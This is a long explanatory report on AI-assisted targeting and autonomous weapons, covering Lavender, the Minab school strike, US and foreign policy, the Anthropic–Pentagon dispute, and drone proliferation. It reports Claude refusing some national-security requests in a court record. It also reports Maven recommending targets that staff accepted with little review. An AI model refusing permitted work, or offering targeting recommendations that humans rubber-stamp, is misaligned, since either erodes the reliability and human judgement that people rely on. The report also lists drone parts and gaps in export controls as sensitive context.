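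The other experiment suggests that training may not stop people from following bad advice from AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave medical cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. Half saw sound advice from a language model, and half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, although the doctors were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small and had not been peer reviewed. Still, the doctors had time to think and knew their subject well, advantages that people in a targeting cell often lack.

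### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The most detailed allegations of nominal approval concern Lavender, which reportedly scores people in Gaza as possible targets. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published an investigation based on the testimony of six intelligence officers. They also shared the testimony with the Guardian, and Fortune (2024) summarised the investigation. In an excerpt published by Longreads (2024), one officer says that humans often served only as a "rubber stamp" and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person was male.

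Another officer said that the system listed 37,000 people as potential targets at its peak, as quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. Reviewing all of them at 20 seconds each would take

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

At the reported pace, ten officers working eight hours a day could review everyone on the list in less than three days. If they spent half an hour on each person, they would need 18,500 hours, or about 231 working days. The calculation shows how little scrutiny the reported pace allows, but no one is known to have reviewed the whole list this way. The army did not attack everyone on the list, and officers may have spent much longer on some names.

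The officers also said that the army approved wide use of Lavender after it was right about 90% of the time in a sample. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would be on the list by mistake. Checking that a target is male would remove very few of them, even if an officer did it perfectly. It would catch a woman using a phone that once belonged to a fighter, but not a policeman or a fighter's male cousin with similar contacts.

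Not all of the officers regretted this. One told the Guardian that the machine was more trustworthy than soldiers grieving after 7 October: "The machine did it coldly." Officers also described constant pressure for more targets, and a slower process could not have supplied them.

The Israeli army denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. Its statement, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The army's directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians.

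The two accounts conflict over what Lavender does, but they conflict less than they seem to over how people used it, because the army mostly described its rules and the officers described their daily work. The directives may well have required an independent examination that officers under pressure cut to 20 seconds, and the army's statement does not include how long examinations took. The army's records could settle the matter, but *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the army's systems. On the available evidence, RUSI thinks the tools have improved speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools used in Gaza and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, so even a careful officer who consulted them might have been misled.

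### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, and other counts range from 168 to more than 175. Most of the dead were children. In public discussion, people have often blamed AI, but some parts of that claim are much better supported than others.

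The best-supported explanation is that the United States was responsible for the attack on the Iranian school. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily reached this conclusion, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) gave similar accounts from their own sources. President Trump had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame. The Pentagon had still not published the investigation in late October, although officials told Bloomberg that it had been effectively complete for months, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

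Most accounts also agree that the underlying error was in the main American targeting database, which still listed the school as part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The school stood on land that had belonged to the compound, but walls and separate entrances had divided the two by 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. NDTV adds that intelligence analysts noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database.

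The armed forces' heavy use of AI in the campaign is also well established. Their main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and helps staff choose targets and weapons. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials confirmed the system's role in selecting priority targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, though many teams worked in parallel and much of the preparation came earlier.

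The claim that AI contributed to this strike rests on anonymous sources. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. They also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on the software because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company reportedly added a function that rechecks targets for signs that they should be disqualified.

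CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In Bloomberg's account, people instead trusted software to warn them. Both accounts could be true if different staff used different programs, but better warnings would have helped only in the situation Bloomberg described.

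Reports also conflict about Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes it as ranking targets and drafting legal justifications, while The New York Times reported that it "does not directly create targets". None of these reports establishes that Claude was involved in choosing the school, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part.

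Some claims about the Minab school strike go beyond the evidence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* correctly notes that the reporting doesn't show a machine independently deciding to attack the school. The reporting also doesn't show that image recognition failed. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, but the school seems to have reached the target list through an old database entry. Image recognition applied to a recent picture might even have detected the football pitch. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on former officials and separates human error from the software's role too neatly. Staff probably failed to update the record, but software that turned it into a recommended target could have made the failure harder to see.

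The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is very probably right, but the value of that decision depended on whether the person could discover that the record was wrong. Bloomberg's sources said that Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require one to. The one remaining specialist would have needed about 167 hours to spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets.

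The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about precautions because the intelligence was outdated. Both criticisms hold whether or not the software contributed, because the law requires people to verify targets, and public images of the school were available.

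### The responsibility gap

If an autonomous weapon strikes a school that nobody chose as a target, it may be unclear whom to blame. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow based an argument against autonomous weapons on this problem in *Killer Robots* (2007). His premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He sees this as part of the respect owed even to enemies. He then considers who could be responsible when a highly autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime.

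The programmers might have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns from experience, the less they can predict what it will do. The officer who launched it did not choose the target or know what it would be. The machine cannot be held responsible, because it cannot suffer and punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to control fully but not autonomous enough to be fully responsible for what they do.

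One common reply is that launching the weapon is itself a choice. An officer who fires an inaccurate rocket into a town is responsible for the deaths even though he couldn't know which house it would hit. Likewise, an officer who sends a lorry-hunting drone into a town has accepted a known risk of killing civilians. If a targeting error was foreseeable, the people who tested, approved or launched the weapon can be held responsible. If nobody could have foreseen it, the death resembles one caused by an unforeseeable fault in an aircraft, and few people think such faults make aircraft immoral.

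This reply works well for today's weapons, which are much simpler than the ones Sparrow had in mind, but it leaves a legal problem. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and lawyers disagree about when recklessness is enough. An officer who honestly relied on a test report that overstated a weapon's accuracy may be guilty of no crime, and neither may the engineer who wrote the report in good faith. State responsibility fills part of this gap, since a state answers for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations even if no individual is guilty. Victims can then claim against the state, but no individual is tried, and the claim depends on the state admitting what happened or on a court having jurisdiction.

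When human approval is nominal, the person who gives it can be blamed unfairly. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which he had little control, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve each target could easily become one. His name is on the approval, while the people who set the pace, chose the threshold and decided what the screen showed him are harder to identify.

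Blame for the Minab strike is hard to assign because several people might be responsible, and each can point to someone else's mistake. They include whoever failed to update the database, those who allegedly ignored the warnings, the officials who cut the review staff and the commanders who approved the strike. The investigation probably contains much of the information needed to divide the blame between them. Members of Congress demanded the release of its findings in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

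## National rules and suppliers' conditions

Apart from the general laws of war, most autonomous weapons today are subject only to rules that states write for their own forces and, occasionally, conditions that suppliers put into contracts. The United States has probably published the most detailed national procedure. It is a departmental policy, so the executive can rewrite it without Congress, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it.

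### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use. It leaves out cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines. All the weapons it covers must pass realistic tests and meet the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Many autonomous weapons must also go through a senior review, which works as follows:

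1. The service or agency that wants the weapon works out whether it needs senior review. A working group of officials will advise if asked. A service that claims an exemption is supposed to document the claim.
2. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon.
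3. Before fielding, they review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the research official.
4. If the weapon's algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures later change so much that the old approval no longer covers it, both reviews start again.

Formal development begins only after engineers have a preliminary design, so research and early experiments need no senior approval. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the policy at the Pentagon and later co-wrote the survey on automation bias, said in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. He also said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A prototype does need approval if the armed forces put it into operational use.

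At the development stage, the reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or stop or request an operator's input. The service must also have a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the fielding stage, the service must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and shown that trained operators understand it. It also needs a full legal review, a way of monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings and data, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

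The directive sets no maximum false positive rate. It requires the armed forces to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. According to its glossary, this does not mean the lowest possible risk. The three officials therefore have to decide for themselves how many wrongful strikes are acceptable.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches a road for lorries and attacks them without asking | Yes | It is autonomous and no exemption fits |
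| Drone that follows a vehicle an operator has marked | No | It is semi-autonomous, provided it has no mode meant for choosing targets |
| Warship's gun that shoots down missiles while sailors supervise | No | Supervised local defence of a crewed ship against objects is exempt |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from attacking drones | No | Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects is exempt |
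| Sentry gun that fires at people approaching a base | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only objects as targets |
| Device that selects enemy equipment and disables it without lethal or kinetic force | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects is exempt |

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the armed forces intend to use them. A drone that can search for targets by itself might escape review if the military service intends to use it only against marked vehicles. Commanders in the field would then need approval to use or modify it to hunt for targets, but on some drones this would take only a change to a software setting, which outsiders could hardly detect.

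Retraining creates a similar uncertainty. A new version of a recognition model has to pass tests of its critical safety features, but it needs senior review only if officials consider the change from the previous version substantial. As the camouflage experiments showed, a model can look better overall while getting worse at recognizing one kind of target.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive neither defines that phrase nor limits how long a waiver lasts.

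### Whether a human must approve every attack

American policy does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the policy's 2012 edition neither banned autonomous weapons nor contained the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 edition does not contain the phrase either. Requiring approval for each attack would also make the senior review pointless, since the review exists for weapons that attack without further approval. Commanders can exercise "appropriate" judgement before launch, by choosing the area, the targets and the time.

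Official statements help sustain the belief that the Pentagon's directive requires a human in the loop. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV. That may well describe current practice with AI, but the department can change that practice without changing the directive.

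It is also unclear how often the procedure has been used. Human Rights Watch noted in 2023 that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, and that a Pentagon official would not comment on individual systems. The services may have proposed no weapon that needed the review, or the approvals may have been secret. Without known cases, there is little evidence of how strict the review is.

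### The targeting doctrine and the presidential memorandum

In April 2026, the US military revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the services decide what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it. Bloomberg's reporters saw a copy and reported that a new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

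The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the laws of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. Directive 3000.09 has always allowed supervision "on the loop", in which a human monitors an attack that a machine has started, but the military has changed how it expects to fight. Services that plan for this way of fighting will buy different weapons and train different operators. The public can read only the 2018 edition of the doctrine, which is at least two revisions out of date.

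The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, covers AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It orders the "Secretary of War", the administration's title for the defence secretary, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September. In late July, Just Security described the update as still to come, and no new version is known to have appeared since, so the 2023 edition is the latest public version.

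The memorandum gives few instructions about the content of the new edition. The new edition must "ensure the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers. The memorandum does not mention the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does require AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A supervised weapon could meet that definition without anyone approving its attacks. If the weapon strikes within seconds, corrective action might come only after the first strike.

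### What Congress has added

Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons and has left their approval to the executive. The defence act for the 2024 fiscal year requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and to explain it. The 2025 act added a yearly report, through 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. The 2026 act also requires the department to notify Congress of waivers. Committee members may therefore know much more than the public about how the senior review works.

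A draft for the 2027 fiscal year would go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would write the review process into law, so the executive could no longer abolish it by editing a directive. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe return to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would also forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

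The records and the register would probably be the most useful parts, because investigators could use them to find out how a strike happened. But the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its testing also depends on an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the bill would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, much like Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command. None of this binds the Pentagon unless it is included in the final act.

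### The stated policies of Britain, France, Israel and Russia

Britain's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, replaced an older approach that reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand intent. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon live or by setting its operating limits beforehand. Britain could therefore field a drone that searches for lorries in a confined area, even though the government says it opposes fully autonomous weapons.

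In 2021 France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces ministry, rejected lethal weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and act without any assessment by the military command. It accepted "partially autonomous" weapons under conditions, including limits on their targets, area and time. The ministry took the same position. France too could therefore allow a drone that picks individual lorries as targets within its commander's plan.

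In a 2020 paper for the Geneva experts, Israel said it expects human judgement to be part of any process involving such weapons, but that this judgement may come at different points in a weapon's life, including design and planning. Israel is not known to have published any procedure comparable to Directive 3000.09, so its policy is hard to compare with its practice, as was already the case in the dispute over Lavender.

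Russia accepts that people must control these weapons but says each state should choose the form of control. It considers existing law sufficient. One of its proposed definitions covers only fully autonomous unmanned systems "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any operator involvement. A drone that destroys itself on impact is arguably ordnance. If so, the definition would exclude the Molniya drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, regardless of how it chose its target.

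### How narrowly China defines the weapons it would ban

China has supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but its position paper from that year lists five features that a weapon should have to count as one. This suggests that the ban is less restrictive, relative to the American position, than it first appears. The table compares the five features with those of a mine and of a lorry-hunting drone that has a frozen model and a working abort command.

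| Feature in the Chinese paper | Lorry-hunting drone | Antipersonnel mine |
|---|---|---|
| It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervenes or has control during the whole task | Doubtful, because the operator can abort | Yes |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | No | Usually yes |
| It kills or maims regardless of conditions and targets | No, it looks for lorries | Yes |
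| It learns from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond what people expected | No | No |

If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, neither of these qualifies. The abort command alone would put the drone outside the ban, and so would freezing its model. Few generals would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked regardless of the target, so China would give up very little by banning one. Any weapon with the fourth feature, indiscriminate attack, would probably be unlawful already.

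A later Chinese paper, from 2022, calls weapons with these features "unacceptable" and treats other autonomous weapons as acceptable if humans can suspend them at any time. This condition is more useful because it applies to weapons that armies might build. But the power to suspend a weapon is of little use if the supervisor has only a few seconds to act. China announced its support for a ban in 2018, but only on using the weapons, which would leave states free to develop them.

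### The terms Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

A government's weapons can be limited by its suppliers as well as its own policy, because a supplier can refuse to sell its product for certain uses. Anthropic made the best-known attempt. According to the company's court filing, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September, the department insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

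Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet good enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The company accepted some military work, and its models ran on classified networks during the war against Iran.

The Pentagon objected that a supplier could prevent a lawful mission. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that favours the government, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic had built a version for national security work, but the two restrictions remained. Officials feared that commanders could not be sure the model would work when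 they needed it, though they did not accuse the company of secretly sabotaging it.

In February 2026, President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March, Hegseth sent the company two notices labelling it a supply chain risk, each under a different law. The label stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

June's presidential memorandum then made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

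The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads the memorandum as an order to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. That is a plausible prediction, but the text is somewhat narrower. A government promise not to use a model in a certain weapon does not let the supplier turn the model off, while a model trained to refuse the task comes much closer to what the memorandum forbids.

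### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic challenged the two notices in separate courts and has so far won one case and lost the other. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under a statute that she read as covering adversaries who may sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. She also held that the officials had violated the company's right to free speech.

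The other statute is broader, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might "manipulate" Claude's design to stop it from performing national security work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

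The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work. It does not ban Claude from the rest of the federal government. The majority and Judge Lin do not directly contradict each other, because hostile intent is decisive only under the statute in her case.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider its ruling, if necessary with all its judges. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because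 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. As of 20 November, the request was still pending and the designation remained in force.

### What other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to the extracts it published, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The effect of this restriction depends on what the policy requires, even though it sounds similar to Anthropic's. Directive 3000.09 requires judgement, testing and review, but not approval of each attack, so the clause adds few restrictions beyond the directive's.

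A technical condition may matter more. OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud and would not install them on devices in the field, so a drone that had lost its radio link could not use them. OpenAI also said the agreement refers to the rules as they stood at the time, which would protect the 2023 testing requirements if the new edition of the directive weakened them.

Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work without comparable exceptions. The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. Google's contract reportedly says that its AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives the company no right to veto lawful operations, so the clause is more an expectation than a control.

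### Whether companies should set such limits

The best argument for suppliers' limits is that developers know the weaknesses of their own products. A company that has watched its model fail in unpredictable ways has good reason to refuse to let it choose whom to kill, just as an engine maker may refuse to certify a car engine for an aircraft. Its refusal is especially valuable when the government tests its own weapons in secret and proposes to cut the testing office. The government can also buy from another supplier. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that Anthropic warned that the September ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

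Critics reply that voters elect governments, not software companies, and that a company could as easily impose a bad restriction as a good one. A firm allowed to forbid autonomous weapons could also forbid the use of its software to defend an ally it dislikes. Soldiers could also die if a model refuses a lawful request during an attack.

These objections are much stronger against refusals built into a model than against terms in a contract. A commander cannot easily predict when a model will refuse, but the Pentagon can read a contract before signing it and buy from another supplier if it dislikes the terms. Buying elsewhere would address the Pentagon's complaint about reliability without a blacklist. It would not fully answer the democratic objection, but no one is obliged to sell the government everything it may lawfully use.

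Suppliers' limits are also easy to get around, because a government can hire a rival that is willing to do the work. Google left the Pentagon's Maven project after protests by its employees in 2018, and Palantir later became the project's main supplier. A company can also drop its own limits, as Google did in 2025 when it abandoned its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

The limits also do not cover most of the weapons discussed in this report, because recognising a target such as a lorry does not require a large language model. The computers in the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia were cheap, and developers can train a suitable recogniser without involving a leading AI laboratory. Anthropic's two restrictions did not cover decision-support systems either. Under its terms, Claude could still help staff to rank a thousand targets in a day, provided that a person made the final choice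 about each one.

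## How the technology spreads

An autonomous weapon with learned targeting needs an airframe, a small computer, recognition software, training data, a munition, and people who can make them work together. Most of these have civilian uses, so governments cannot guard them the way they guard the fissile material for nuclear bombs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) draws a similar contrast between nuclear weapons, which need large physical infrastructure, and AI, which advances in small laboratories and computing clusters.

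### What is easy to get and what is scarce

| Part | Availability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Easy | Shops sell civilian drones worldwide, and simple materials are enough for a crude one |
| Computer | Fairly easy | Suitable chips have many civilian uses, and sanctions have not kept them out of Russian drones |
| Recognition software | Easy in a general form | Researchers publish detectors and the code for training them |
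| Training data | Scarce for military targets | Armed forces and their suppliers hold most of the relevant footage |
| Munition | Easy for states, harder for others | Governments control explosives more tightly than electronics |
| Integration and testing | Scarcest | Engineers need skilled operators, realistic trials and repeated reports from the field |

The hardware can be cheap. Civilian engineers and volunteers first built the Molniya, the type of Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, in garages from foam and plywood for about $300, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The Lancet, a Russian loitering munition with similar capabilities, costs about $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the second Molniya model and 400 Lancets.

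All mass-produced Molniya drones have basic terminal guidance, but the standard software only follows an object that moves and stands out from its background. It does not classify the object as a tank or a tractor. The Molniya's low price is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a weapon that can choose targets well.

Data and integration are harder to buy. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, also sells drones that inspect energy infrastructure and look for fires. A Lancet operator described an AI aid called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. CSIS links it to the company's civilian software, IRRA, but the similar name is weak evidence that they are the same program. CSIS argues more convincingly that companies with civilian customers collect more varied data and can test their software more often.

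Kronshtadt, another Russian company, promoted drone swarms from 2021. Despite its government contracts and close ties to state research institutes, CSIS found no evidence that any of the swarms reached the battlefield. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

### How it passes from one user to another

States still supply each other with complete drones and the knowledge to build them. Iran gave Russia its Shahed attack drones and helped it produce them, and Russian engineers then modified the design to make the Geran. CSIS cites reports from 2026 that Iran has used Russian-made Geran-2s against the United Arab Emirates. Improvements made during the war in Ukraine can therefore reach the original supplier. Some Gerans have computer vision for targeting, but CSIS does not say whether those used against the Emirates did.

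Armies at war also copy what works for their own volunteers. In August 2025, Project Archangel, a Russian volunteer network that trains drone operators in about 20 cities, agreed to help the arms maker Kalashnikov choose independent developers' designs for mass production. The state had already taken over the Molniya drone in much the same way.

Open-source software saves developers much of the basic work. Russia's V2U drone reportedly recognises targets with YOLOv5, an object detector whose code is public. CSIS thinks the V2U is "likely" a fully autonomous weapon, partly because the drones recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem. It also describes seven V2Us that left their planned route in May 2025 and attacked a gathering of vehicles and civilians. But V2Us recovered that June and July still had modems, so an operator might have redirected those seven drones.

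Forces that capture a weapon can study its hardware and software. Ukrainian experts who examined recovered V2U drones found signs in the software that Russia was developing versions to carry cargo. A captured recognition model has limited use for the captor, because its makers trained it to find the captor's own vehicles. It could still help the captor design camouflage, or help a third party that faces the same vehicles. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* mentions reluctance to give Ukraine large drones for fear that an enemy would capture their technology.

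The best-documented route is diversion from civilian supply. By January 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence had listed more than 5,350 electronic components recovered from Russian weapons. Among those from drones, CSIS identified 705 components that could support AI (465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors). US-based companies made about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total, but restricted electronics have reached Russia mainly through China. The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI, so it is better evidence of gaps in sanctions than of how many Russian drones recognise targets.

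### Armed groups and criminals

Armed groups have long used mines and booby traps, which are simple autonomous weapons. They also use many drones, but most reports about those drones provide little evidence of learned targeting. War on the Rocks reports that more than 90% of drone attacks by non-state groups occur in the Middle East and North Africa, though a count of attacks does not show whether a pilot or software chose the targets. It also reports that criminal groups in Latin America use drones against the state, each other and the public. Finabel (2026), a research body for European armies, traces the spread of drone know-how from the Middle East to two jihadist groups in Africa, JNIM and ISWAP.

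Pacific Forum states that drug cartels have adopted "AI-enabled drones", but its example is a $5,000 drone that can carry about 35 pounds of drugs or weapons across a border. It says only that autonomous versions "could" identify and target border agents. BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* predicts that insurgents' drones will likely become increasingly autonomous in the long term. Anews reports that the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could more easily get autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them.

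No autonomous attack by such a group appears to be as well documented as the strike in Zaporizhzhia. The lack of documentation is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because investigators rarely reach the places where these groups fight.

State sponsors are a plausible source of more capable systems. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point says Hezbollah and Hamas, both of which had state support, pioneered the use of drones by armed groups because they had greater resources and expertise. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) also attributes the adoption of drones partly to outside help. A sponsor that supplied a trained model with its drones would spare the group the work of collecting and labelling data, though the model might perform badly in unfamiliar terrain.

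### Where export controls stop

CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* describes the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) as a non-binding arrangement among supplier states. Its strictest category covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Governments are expected to refuse these exports except in extraordinary circumstances, according to the United States Studies Centre. Drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload face looser controls. The basic version of the V2U carries up to 3 kg for 40 to 60 km, far below both thresholds for the strictest category.

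Members also interpret the MTCR for themselves. The United States loosened its interpretation in 2020 and again in 2025 to sell more large drones. According to the National Law Review, the government will probably review exports of drones like the Reaper much as it reviews exports of fighter jets. One argument for looser rules is that American restraint helped competitors. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, that restraint created openings for China, which is outside the regime, and Turkey developed its own drone industry after it could not import American models.

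The Wassenaar Arrangement, another group of supplier states, keeps common lists of arms and of civilian goods with military uses. The arms list published by Global Affairs Canada includes drones "specially designed or modified for military use", so even a small finished attack drone needs an export licence. The controls leave a gap when a buyer gets the parts separately and turns them into a weapon at home. The table applies the main controls to a drone that carries 2 kg for 20 km, flies for 40 minutes and recognises vehicles.

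| Control | The finished weapon | Civilian drone, computer and public software bought separately |
|---|---|---|
| MTCR | Outside, because its range is too short | Outside |
| Wassenaar arms list | Inside | Outside, unless someone has designed or modified them for military use |
| Wassenaar list of civilian goods | Not the relevant list | Depends on flight time, sensors and other technical limits; public software is generally exempt |
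| Arms Trade Treaty | Doubtful, because states may disagree over whether it is a combat aircraft or a missile | Generally outside |
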